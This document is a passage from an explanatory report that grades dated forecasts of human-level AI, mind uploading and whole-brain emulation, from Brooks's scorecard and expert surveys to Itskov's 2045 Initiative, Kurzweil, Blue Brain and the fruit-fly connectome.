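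Marcus also sees Astra as a vindication. For almost a decade he has argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit rules and facts that a program can manipulate. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact shorthand and used them to plan. That fits his view of what intelligent systems need, but it less clearly supports his view of how to build them, because OpenAI hasn't explained whether its engineers designed this ability or it came from training.

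### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight on 1 January 2018, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that they held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. That August he closed seven more ahead of their dates, which left 19 open. These are some of the most informative:

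| Prediction of 2018 | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A new "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | He counts language models as a hit |
| A widely available conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't repeat itself | 2025 | Too optimistic, by his own grading |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Too optimistic |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | He calls it correct early |
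| A driverless taxi that picks people up anywhere in part of a big US city | Not before 2032 | Open, or already wrong |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Most of his predictions are that something won't happen before a certain year. Such a prediction is correct if progress is slow or if the thing never happens. It is a useful reply to a company that promises robots next year, but getting ten of them right can show little more than caution. His predictions with both an earliest and a latest year are much harder to get right.

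Brooks's most successful prediction is one of these. He wrote in 2018 that the next big thing would appear between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. Language models became a sensation in 2023, and they depend on a paper from 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the year. Counting the prediction as correct is also more generous than he acknowledges. He specified something "beyond deep learning", but his own explanation of how language models work makes clear that they are deep learning on a larger scale, so a strict grader would mark the prediction wrong.

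Brooks's treatment of taxis has a similar problem. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he says he originally meant cars that drive without human help, and that Waymo's taxis don't qualify because remote staff can tell them what to do. He relaxes this rule for his prediction about 50 cities and still expects to be right, since Waymo operated in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. But if Waymo counts, his prediction about picking people up anywhere, which he leaves open until 2032, has already failed, because Waymo's cars do that in San Francisco.

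Brooks has been most convincing about robots. No laboratory had shown a robot that could reliably help an old person out of bed, wash them or take them to the toilet. Nobody had shown one that could carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door either, a job a nine-year-old could do. He had expected a laboratory demonstration of the parcel robot in 2025 at the earliest, and now doubts there will be one this decade. Chatbot scores are almost no guide to whether AI can do these tasks, which it would have to do to meet any definition of human-level AI that includes physical work.

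### What the panels expect

The dates from surveys and forecasting sites vary by more than twenty years:

| Panel | Outcome | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, later survey | Same | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts, 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
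| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI | October 2032 |

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, about 13 years earlier than the date from a similar survey in 2022. But the answers depend heavily on wording. The researchers also estimated when machines could fully take over every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too, so the 69-year gap makes little sense. It suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

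The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, reported its latest panel in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would delay the date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median date of 2050 assumes that they do. Combining the two medians gives a chance of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050, so the overall 50% date is later than 2050.

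Metaculus's easier question requires one system to pass several tests, including a fairly short Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The harder one requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, and to control a robot that assembles a model car. The robot requirement helps explain why the two dates are four years apart. Brooks expects the hands of robots in everyday use to remain "pathetic" beyond 2036, though a single laboratory robot might assemble a model car before then.

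All these forecasts predate Astra. They would probably be somewhat earlier now, especially on Metaculus, where people can change their forecasts at any time.

### Why the panels missed the benchmarks

The panels' record on shorter questions gives a reason to think their dates are too late. In a tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how well models would do on three benchmarks by June 2025. These are the median probabilities they gave to the results that models achieved:

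| Benchmark | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21% | 9% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 44% | 20% |

If these are scored as three ordinary forecasts, the experts get a Brier score of about 0.50 and the superforecasters about 0.78. Answering 50% each time would score 0.25. The three benchmarks aren't really independent, though, because a forecaster who underestimated language models on one would probably get all three wrong.

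In 2022, the same people also estimated when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, but it happened in 2025.

Correcting the panels' AGI dates by the same factor assumes that human-level AI is the same kind of problem as an olympiad, only larger, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected a wait of 24 years. Dividing this by 8/3 gives nine years, or 2032, which is much closer to what company heads say.

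A benchmark needs clear questions and answers that someone can mark, which many jobs lack. The same conditions let companies train a model by having it try a problem many times and rewarding success. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI forecasting, shows the difference between benchmarks and jobs in its grading of ten predictions for 2026. The forecaster gave AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones.

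By mid-August, AI had clearly exceeded the mathematics prediction that the forecaster had thought 80% likely. Several systems had got full marks at the 2026 olympiad, and agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checkable proofs. A model had also finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, perhaps as fast as a ten-year-old. But nobody had publicly shown an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, which the forecaster had also thought 80% likely, and a wedding for 100 guests was far beyond what AI could do. Each step in planning a wedding is easy, but it is hard to deal with dozens of vendors and guests for months without one expensive mistake.

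Milestones arrived 30 to 50% faster than predicted, but the forecaster didn't automatically bring the dates for bigger milestones forward by as much, because the tasks were partly chosen for being easy to specify, which favours AI. The same caution is probably right for the panels. Their misses are evidence that they underestimate AI and should move their dates earlier, but don't show by how much, because progress on the last and messiest jobs could be slow even if models get top marks on every exam.

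Astra set records in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3, but at launch it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as its predecessor. Someone who had looked only at the record-breaking tests would have overestimated how much the model had improved overall.

### Money and inside knowledge

Huang is the easiest speaker to suspect of a sales pitch. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in a September post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting a version that said 300,000. He also promised that 400,000 more processors were coming. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and Huang obviously did. TechSpot made the same point in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

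Son has a similar interest, because SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors. Musk, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all need huge sums for computers, and that money is easier to raise for a machine that will do most human work within a few years than for a useful office program. Hassabis has also admitted that he sometimes speaks urgently to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. This motive is respectable, but it still gives him a reason other than accuracy to choose an early date.

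However, the desire to sell doesn't explain everything the companies do. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI later abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. A company might exaggerate danger to make its product seem powerful, but giving up a release costs money, so the people involved probably believe much of what they say.

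Company heads also see models months before outsiders do, and they know what their researchers are trying next. Marcus complained that enthusiasts got an early look at Astra and sceptics didn't. Brundage's bet is useful evidence because he had already left OpenAI when he accepted odds of ten to one against himself. He may have shared his former colleagues' optimism, but he was no longer paid to promote it.

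Inside knowledge helps most with forecasts about the next few months and about tasks similar to the tests a laboratory already runs. It seems to help much less with predicting how quickly the rest of the world will change. Amodei knew better than almost anyone what the next models could do, and his forecast about code may have been roughly right within his own company, but it was wrong about everyone else's code just six months ahead. Forecasts of human-level AI probably have the same weakness, because most definitions of it depend on many kinds of work that no AI company does itself.

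Sceptics have interests too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising AI companies, and Brooks criticises the makers of walking robots while his own company sells wheeled warehouse robots. But Brooks dated his predictions and has reported his misses every year, and Marcus has offered to pay if he is wrong. None of the company heads in the table has kept a comparable public record of his own forecasts, which would be an easy way to show that the early dates are not just marketing.

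## Dated promises of mind uploading

Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders in November 2025 that people would probably be able to upload an approximate copy of their minds into a robot in less than 20 years. In 2011, the Russian internet entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative, which aimed to make people immortal by 2045 by moving their minds into machines. He published a timetable of four stages, and the deadlines for the first two have passed.

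### Itskov's four stages

ABC News' *Human Immortality in 33 Years Claims Dmitry Itskov's 2045 Initiative* (2012) gives the timetable from the initiative's website. A brain-computer interface is a device that turns brain signals into commands.

| Stage | Dates | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar A | 2015–2020 | A robotic copy of a human body that someone controls remotely through a brain-computer interface |
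| Avatar B | 2020–2025 | A robot body that can receive a person's brain at the end of life |
| Avatar C | 2030–2035 | A robot with an artificial brain that can receive a person's personality at the end of life |
| Avatar D | 2040–2045 | A holographic body |

The initiative went further in a video manifesto, which Danaylov (2012) reproduces as text in *2045*. The initiative expected Avatar A to become "as popular as a car". By 2025, robot bodies would transmit complete sensations from all five senses to their operators, and the first successful transfer of a personality would follow in 2035. The manifesto's deadline for the hologram bodies was 2050, five years later than the website's. A hologram is a pattern of light and can't think, so presumably a computer elsewhere would run the mind.

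Only the last two stages involve uploading. Avatar A leaves the brain where it is and Avatar B moves it to a new container, so even success with Avatars A and B would show very little about whether anyone can copy a mind.

### The two stages already due

The easiest version of Avatar A came true in 2012, almost as soon as the initiative published it. A student lying in a brain scanner in Israel steered a small humanoid robot in France by imagining moving his hands and legs.

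UPI (2013) reported a stricter goal, that by 2020 a person would mentally "occupy" an android and feel some sensation through it. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh partly achieved this in 2016. When they touched the fingers of a robotic hand, Nathan Copeland, a paralysed man with electrodes in the area of his brain that handles touch, could usually tell which finger it was. But he controlled and felt only one hand, not a whole body.

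The manifesto's version failed badly. The world has more than a billion cars, but probably no more than a few hundred people have ever controlled a device with a brain implant. The promise about the five senses also failed. Itskov told Digital Trends that science could already transfer four of them and that taste wouldn't be difficult. In 2026, cochlear implants give many deaf people useful hearing, but artificial touch and sight are still crude, and no robot gives its operator anything close to the full experience of having a body.

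Avatar B failed completely, because nobody has transplanted a human brain. Itskov imagined a patient waking from the anaesthetic in a new body. Probably the best-known related experiment was published in 2019, when Nenad Sestan's group at Yale University restored some cell activity in pigs' brains four hours after death and kept it going for six hours. The brains showed no sign of consciousness, and the researchers were prepared to stop the experiment if any appeared. Avatar B would require keeping a conscious brain healthy for years while replacing its connections to the eyes, ears and spinal cord.

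### What a brain implant reads

Itskov cited progress in brain-computer interfaces as evidence that the later stages were realistic. *This is what the world will look like In 2045* (Dillow and Krasnove, 2013) repeats the argument, saying that prosthetic limbs controlled by brain signals had been science fiction ten years earlier and that the audience at Itskov's New York congress had just seen a "mind-controlled" one. But Robohub's *Dreaming of robot avitars* points out that the arm responded to muscle signals. Its wearer, Nigel Ackland, tensed the muscles in what remained of his arm, and sensors with no connection to his brain detected this.

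Brain implants have improved a lot since then. In 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, used an implant from Musk's company Neuralink to move a cursor and play chess. Later users have controlled a robotic arm. The same year, a team at the University of California, Davis reported that its implant could turn the attempted speech of a man with motor neurone disease into text, with about 97% of the words correct.

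These are impressive medical results, but they involve reading very little of the brain. In a simple version, software calculates how fast the cursor should move to the right from the activity at each of the implant's n electrodes:

speed = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the firing rate of the neurons near one electrode. Each w is a weight that the software learns while the person imagines following a moving dot. A second set of weights gives the vertical speed. Newer programs do the same job with a neural network instead of the formula.

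The result is two numbers at each moment. Two people trying to move the cursor left could produce the same two numbers even if one were thinking about lunch and the other about a funeral. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. It can work with so few because the user's brain learns to control it. Randal Koene, the initiative's own science director, acknowledges this about simple prostheses in *Review of GF2045-2013 in New York*, where he writes that "the brain does the heavy lifting".

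Theodore Berger's memory implant is better evidence for Itskov, because it deals with memory instead of movement. Berger, an engineer at the University of Southern California, studied the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps turn short-term memories into lasting ones. His device recorded the signals entering the hippocampus, calculated what a healthy one would send out, and delivered that pattern through electrodes. *The world according to Itskov* (Dambrot, 2013) reports that Berger's team could give one animal a pattern recorded from another, and that the second animal then behaved as if it had formed the memory itself.

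In the rat experiments, though, the memory was which of two levers the animal had just pressed. The device influenced how the brain stored this one bit of information but did not store it itself. Berger correctly predicted human trials within a few years. In 2018 he and his colleagues reported that patients with epilepsy did about a third better on a memory test when the device stimulated the hippocampus with their own recorded patterns, but the memories still stayed in the patients' brains.

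Better implants could still help with uploading, because researchers would need to measure how the parts of a brain behave before they could copy it. But moving a cursor requires so few measurements that an implant's success at it doesn't show how close researchers are to copying a brain.

### The New York congress and what followed

Itskov held his first congress in Moscow in 2012 and his second at New York's Lincoln Center on 15 and 16 June 2013. The speakers included Ray Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the geneticist George Church, a swami and a retired archbishop. MIT Technology Review (2013) counted more than 230 journalists.

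The congress's main attraction was supposed to be a robotic copy of Itskov's head. In April, the organisers had promised to unveil the world's most human-like android head (Global Future 2045, 2013). It arrived late, and Itskov kept it backstage because he wasn't satisfied with it. According to Robohub's *Global Future 2045 takes a hard look at today* (2013), he also dropped its maker, David Hanson, from the programme. The delay showed that the initiative couldn't reliably predict its own work two months ahead, though it is weak evidence about events in 2045.

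The famous names are also weaker support than they seem. More than 20 speakers, including Kurzweil and Berger, signed an open letter asking the United Nations to support the project, according to Global Future 2045's *22 Leading Scientists, Technologists, Entrepreneurs and Spiritual Leaders Issue Open Letter* (2013). But in Gizmodo's *Millionaire in the machine*, Berger called Itskov's goal "an open question", and Church described Itskov as "a student". A neuroscientist can want to discuss uploading, or accept a paid trip to New York, without believing in the timetable.

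Itskov compared his plan to the American space programme, according to Fortune's *How would you like to invest in immortality* (2013). When President Kennedy set the goal of landing on the Moon in 1961, engineers already had rockets that could reach space and understood the physics of getting there. They mostly needed money and labour, which Armstrong and Sotala call grind. Nobody in 2013 knew how to read a personality from a brain, so Itskov also needed scientific discoveries, which funding can't guarantee by a set date.

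Itskov also lacked the money. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion at the time. The congress cost $3 million, including payments to speakers, according to MIT Technology Review, and Gizmodo gives the same figure for everything Itskov would have spent on the initiative by then. If both figures are right, almost nothing went to laboratories. Itskov hoped to raise several hundred million dollars and had written to the billionaires on Forbes's list, but Digital Trends found none who had publicly contributed. IEEE Spectrum's *Do billionaires crave eternal life* called his timetable "convenient" because the people he was asking were about 66 on average. Under the Maes–Garreau law, forecasters tend to expect a technology within their own lifetimes, and here the timetable suited the lifetimes of potential donors.

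Some research did follow. Popular Science's *Billionaires* (2012) reports the initiative's claim that it had hired 30 scientists, and Koene mentions early funding for a Russian theoretical project on reverse-engineering the brain. Governments paid for far more research, including a $100 million American brain research programme whose White House launch Church and another speaker, Ed Boyden of MIT, had recently attended.

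In his review of the congress, Koene predicted that if research tools kept improving, it would be feasible by 2018 to begin a project to analyse and emulate the brain of a fruit fly. Dambrot's article changed this to 2018 as the projected date for "successfully emulating" the fly's brain. Koene's forecast held up fairly well, since researchers published images of an entire fly brain in 2018, detailed enough to trace its wiring, but Dambrot's version proved wrong. A reader who saw only Dambrot's version would wrongly conclude that Koene had missed by years.

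The initiative seems to have had little public activity since 2016, when the BBC made a documentary about Itskov. The Independent reported at the time that Itskov, then 35, still hoped to transfer his consciousness to a computer, a robot or a hologram. He doesn't appear to have announced the project's end, but there is little sign that work continues on any of the four stages.

### Pearson's PlayStation comparison

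Ian Pearson, BT's futurologist, based his 2005 forecasts on computing power. In the *Observer* interview *2050* (2005), he said he thought it was possible to make a conscious computer with superhuman intelligence before 2020, and that it "would definitely have emotions". He also predicted that people would be able to download their minds into a machine by 2050. Engadget's *Pearson sees downloaded brains in our future* (2005) adds that most people would have to wait until 2075 or 2080 because only the rich could afford it at first.

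TerraDaily reports that Pearson extrapolated these dates from the rate at which computers were improving. According to BetaNews' *Excuse Me, I Have To Download* (2005), he gave an example that is unusually easy to check, saying that the PlayStation 3 was 1% as powerful as a human brain and that the PlayStation 5 would probably be about as powerful as one.

Sony advertised the PlayStation 3 in 2005 as doing 2 trillion calculations per second, so by Pearson's estimate the brain does about 200 trillion. The PlayStation 5, which went on sale in November 2020, does about 10 trillion, or 5% of the brain's total. Sony's figure for the PlayStation 3 was generous, and a more realistic one might make the PlayStation 5 equal to a quarter of a brain. In either case, Pearson was too optimistic about computing power, the part of his forecast that past trends should predict best.

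His forecast of superhuman intelligence also failed. The best language models of 2020 could write fluent paragraphs but often made mistakes in simple arithmetic. He could reply that he had said such a machine was possible, not that anyone would build it, but that would make the forecast almost impossible to disprove.

Whether a computer had emotions in 2020 can't be scored, for the same reason as other claims about machine feelings. Pearson's own example was an aeroplane so terrified of crashing that it would do anything to stay in the air. Engineers can get much of that behaviour from computers that nobody thinks are afraid. Since 1988, for example, the Airbus A320's computers have normally stopped its pilots from flying so slowly that the aircraft stalls.

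In 2009 Pearson was still predicting conscious machines by 2020. A letter in Times Higher Education quotes him as also citing "more rapid reverse engineering of brain processes". That argument would have been stronger if he had shown how quickly researchers were learning to understand the brain. The letter's writer objected that computers still had no real grasp of what language means. Language models have since made that objection much weaker, but the writer was right to doubt the date.

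### Kurzweil's and Musk's dates

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection for successful uploading. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expected it a few years later, in the early 2040s, but kept his dates for human-level AI and the Singularity. Nanobots, machines small enough to travel through the brain's blood vessels, would copy the information that makes up a living person's memories and personality. The year 2045, often associated with his uploading prediction, is his date for the Singularity.

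At Itskov's congress, Kurzweil said that by 2045 people would be able to expand their intelligence a billion-fold. He based this on how much computation it takes to simulate a brain, according to the Live Science article "The Singularity Is Near". The interpretation of the Singularity as digital immortality came from Itskov and others, though Kurzweil encouraged them by calling his talk "Immortality by 2045".

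Musk's claim is newer and vaguer. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says Human Consciousness Could Live Inside Robots Within 20 Years* reports that he suggested using a Neuralink device to take an "approximate snapshot" of someone's mind and uploading it to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. He also said the copy wouldn't be identical to the person, according to UNN's *Human consciousness can be uploaded to Optimus robots*. That qualification is sensible, but it leaves the forecast without a clear test, because even a chatbot trained on someone's emails is an approximate copy in some sense.

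Musk bases his date on Neuralink's implant, which already exists and so sounds more practical than Kurzweil's nanobots. But the implant records from only a tiny part of the brain. Recording activity also isn't the same as reading stored memories, because most of what people remember isn't on their minds at any given moment. Musk would need a way to scan the rest of the brain, or to work out its memories from the activity he can record, and he hasn't published a detailed plan for either.

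### What faster computers leave out

Koene lists four requirements for emulation, and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns covers only one of them, a computer to run it on. Researchers also need a map of the brain's structure, measurements of how its parts behave, and repeated tests to find out which details matter. If all four are necessary, then:

date of uploading = the latest of the four dates on which each requirement is met

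Suppose the computer is ready in 2025, the tests in 2040, the map in 2050 and the measurements in 2060. Uploading then becomes possible in 2060, and having the computer ten years earlier wouldn't change that. The trend in computing power gives only the earliest date at which uploading could happen, because it can't be used to predict how long the tests, map and measurements will take.

The hardware may already be fast enough by Kurzweil's standard. In the 2005 book, he estimated that uploading a particular person would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times more than simulating a typical brain's functions. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed around 2025. That year, the American supercomputer El Capitan exceeded it in a test that allows less precise arithmetic. Nobody can upload a mouse, let alone a person, because nobody has the brain data to load onto the computer.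 This doesn't refute Kurzweil, who expected uploading to come more than a decade after the hardware, but it does show that reaching his hardware target is little evidence that uploading is near.

He proposes nanobots to fill the gap, but their development is far behind that of computers. At the 2013 congress, Michel Maharbiz of the University of California, Berkeley, described "neural dust", thousands of wireless sensors, each 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres across, that would float in the brain. The version his group tested in rats in 2016 was about three millimetres long and recorded from a nerve and a muscle, not the brain. Later devices are much smaller, but researchers still have to implant them, and they can't travel through blood vessels to billions of neurons.

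Even a complete scan would still need to be interpreted. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who supports uploading, told the congress that the connections between neurons encode a person's identity. But Dambrot reports that he considered it an open question which chemical details at those connections and inside the neurons must be preserved to keep memories intact. A faster computer could help test the answers, but it couldn't recover details the scan missed.

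Some scientists reject the whole approach. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis says that the brain "is not computable", according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space*. The physicist Roger Penrose argued at the congress that consciousness depends on quantum physics. If he is right, no ordinary computer could run an uploaded mind, however fast it was. Most neuroscientists don't accept his theory, and Minsky told the same audience that he saw no theoretical objection to copying a mind. But a forecast based on computing power has to assume that Penrose and Nicolelis are wrong, and growth in computing power is no evidence that they are.

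### Scoring the promises

By December 2026 only the earlier promises have fallen due:

| Promise | Deadline | Ground offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itskov: thought-controlled robot bodies as popular as cars | 2020 | Progress in implants and robots | Failed |
| Itskov: a person occupies an android and feels something | 2020 | Same | Partly met, with a hand |
| Itskov: a human brain in a robot body | 2025 | Same, and the space programme | Failed |
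| Pearson: a computer with superhuman intelligence | 2020 | Computing power | Failed |
| Pearson: that computer has emotions | 2020 | Computing power | Cannot be scored |
| Itskov: a personality in an artificial brain | 2035 | A plan to reverse-engineer the brain | Open |
| Kurzweil: a copy of a living person's mind | Early 2040s | Computing power and nanobots | Open |
| Musk: an approximate snapshot of a mind in a robot | November 2045 | Neuralink's implant | Open, with no clear test |
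| Pearson: people download their minds | 2050 | Computing power | Open |

The failure of Avatar B is a reason to doubt Itskov's judgement of timelines. It doesn't prove that Avatar C will fail, because building an artificial brain doesn't require first transplanting a natural one. But his 2035 date also depended on a huge research project that was supposed to start in 2030, and there is no sign that he has the money for it.

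Judging the open forecasts requires a test that a good imitation can't pass. Before the scan, the person could privately learn the answers to 20 random questions, such as which of four meaningless words goes with a picture, and never write them down or tell anyone. The copy would then answer the same questions. A chatbot trained on the person's letters could only guess, which would give about five correct answers on average, with about a 4 in a million chance of 15 or more. A real copy of the brain's memories should do about as well as the person.

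## Simulating a whole brain: the ten-year promise of 2009 and what has been built

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TED Global conference in Oxford that building a human brain was "not impossible" and that "we can do it in 10 years", as Fildes reported for the BBC in *Artificial brain ’10 years away’*. He said that if he succeeded, he would send a hologram to TED to give a talk. His goal was easier than Itskov's because the brain didn't have to be a copy of a particular person's. Nobody had built it by July 2019, when the ten years ended.

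### Why Markram expected it by 2019

Markram directed the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Its eventual goal was a biologically accurate software replica of the human brain. In Fitzgerald's *Mind over matter* (2006), Markram recalled that journalists and other researchers "said it was complete B.S." He conceded that such a replica was more than a few years away.

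By 2009 the project had simulated elements of a rat's brain, and New Atlas reported that the team would next concentrate on the neocortical column, a pillar of tissue about half a millimetre wide. Like Kurzweil, Markram saw the neocortex as many copies of one unit. On that view, a team that could build one column could get most of the way to a brain by building more.

A rat's cortical column has about 10,000 neurons and a human brain about 86 billion, 8.6 million times as many. To get from one to the other in ten years, the project would have had to double its model's size about every five months. But the fastest supercomputer of June 2019 was only about 130 times as fast as the fastest of June 2009. Markram could have reached 86 billion neurons in time only by making each simulated neuron much simpler.

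In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain. Markram wrote an open letter accusing him of "mass deception", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. Markram didn't accept that IBM had simulated a cat's brain, because its model treated neurons as simple points, without the branches and ion channels that Blue Brain modelled.

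*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons, which researchers at Fudan University in China ran on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). By neuron count alone, it could be said to fulfil Markram's promise, five years late. But the model ran at 1/120th of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, and the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, five to ten times too few. By the standard Markram applied to IBM, this isn't a human brain either.

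### The Human Brain Project

Markram's promise attracted public money. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which took over many of Blue Brain's goals and had a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade, according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025.

In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission threatening to boycott the project. They thought its approach was too narrow and its management not open enough. They also objected that its leaders had dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from its core. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015, and Markram lost his leading role. From then on the project put most of its effort into tools, brain atlases and shared computing for other researchers.

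The project ended in September 2023, after spending about €600 million. It had produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, an online research platform called EBRAINS, and personalised models that doctors were testing as a way to locate the source of epileptic seizures. These results are useful, but none is a working model of a human brain.

Blue Brain continued separately with Swiss funding until the end of 2024. Its best-known result, published in 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons in a piece of rat cortex smaller than a grain of rice. An anonymous reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 paper about brain models, calls Blue Brain a "failed" mega-project. That is a fair description of the ten-year promise, but it is harsh on the project's data and software, which other researchers still use.

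Blue Brain had no map of the connections in the piece of cortex it modelled, so its software used cell shapes and statistics to estimate where connections were likely. More computing power would have allowed a larger model, but its connections would still have been estimates.

### The steps of emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from a roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University published in 2008. Under these definitions, a model that only matches a brain's outputs is a simulation, not an emulation. The report calls a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

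Making one takes roughly six steps:

1. Preserve the brain. Researchers use chemicals to fix its structure in place. The animal is dead by this stage, so they must make any recordings of its living brain beforehand.
2. Image it. They stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope.
3. Trace the neurons. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which mostly consist of splitting one neuron into pieces or merging two into one.
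4. Infer how each connection behaves. The images show how many synapses (contact points) one neuron makes on another, but not how strong they are or how long a signal takes to cross them.
5. Run the model. A computer repeatedly calculates how each neuron responds to the signals it receives.
6. Check it against the living animal. A good model should predict brain recordings its makers didn't use to build it, produce the right behaviour in a virtual body, and respond correctly when researchers switch a neuron off.

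The fourth step is the hardest to do properly. The simplest shortcut is to give every neuron the same properties, in what neuroscientists call a leaky integrate-and-fire model. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, and the total drains away again in a fraction of a second. If the total reaches a threshold first, the neuron fires and starts again from zero. The effect of neuron A on neuron B is then:

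effect = s × n × g

Here n is the number of synapses from A to B on the map, and s is +1 if A excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. The modellers find the last term, g, by trial and error and use the same value for the whole brain.

Suppose the threshold is 7 and g is 0.3. If A has 20 synapses on B, its signal adds 6, and B stays silent. If neuron C, with 10 synapses, fires at the same moment, the total is 9 and B fires. If an inhibitory neuron with 10 synapses also fires, the total falls back to 6 and B stays silent. But if A's synapses are actually twice as strong as average, A alone would make B fire, and the model would wrongly predict that B stays silent even though every connection on the map was correct.

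Recordings from living brains can correct such errors. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data researchers can record at once has grown about a hundredfold since the 2008 roadmap, but nobody has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each one fire. Imaging preserved tissue is easier to scale up because the tissue doesn't move and researchers can take as long as they need.

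### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work. They pieced it together from several worms and found about 5,000 chemical synapses. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms, but nobody has emulated one.

One reason is that signals in most of the worm's neurons probably rise and fall gradually, whereas the simple model assumes that neurons fire in an all-or-nothing way. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry a signal between neurons with no direct connection. In 2023 a team stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring diagram would predict.

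Recording the worm's neural activity is also hard. In one of the largest datasets, researchers filmed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, recording about 150 head neurons (half the worm's total) less than twice a second. Schons notes that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second and that its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

OpenWorm's volunteers have been building a virtual worm since 2011. It can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, its neurons send signals to its body and get none back, so it can't react to anything it touches. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, responds to its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag. Neither comes close to doing everything a real worm does, such as learning to avoid smells it associates with harm.

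Sceptics often ask why anyone should expect researchers to emulate a human brain when they can't emulate a worm's 300 neurons. Schons replies that small animals can be harder to record than larger ones, and that until recently nobody had the tools to collect the data. He has a point, since the difficulty of recording a moving worm is weak evidence about whether a fly can be emulated. But the worm also shows that an emulation may not soon follow a finished map.

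### The fruit fly's map

In October 2024 a group of laboratories called the FlyWire Consortium published a complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain. It contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, estimates that proofreading the first version took 33 person-years.

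Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a leaky integrate-and-fire model the same year. When they switched on the virtual neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats with. The model correctly predicted which neurons a real fly needs to start feeding, and it did something similar for grooming. That is impressive for a model in which all the neurons follow the same rule, and it shows that the wiring alone contains a lot of information about what a circuit does.

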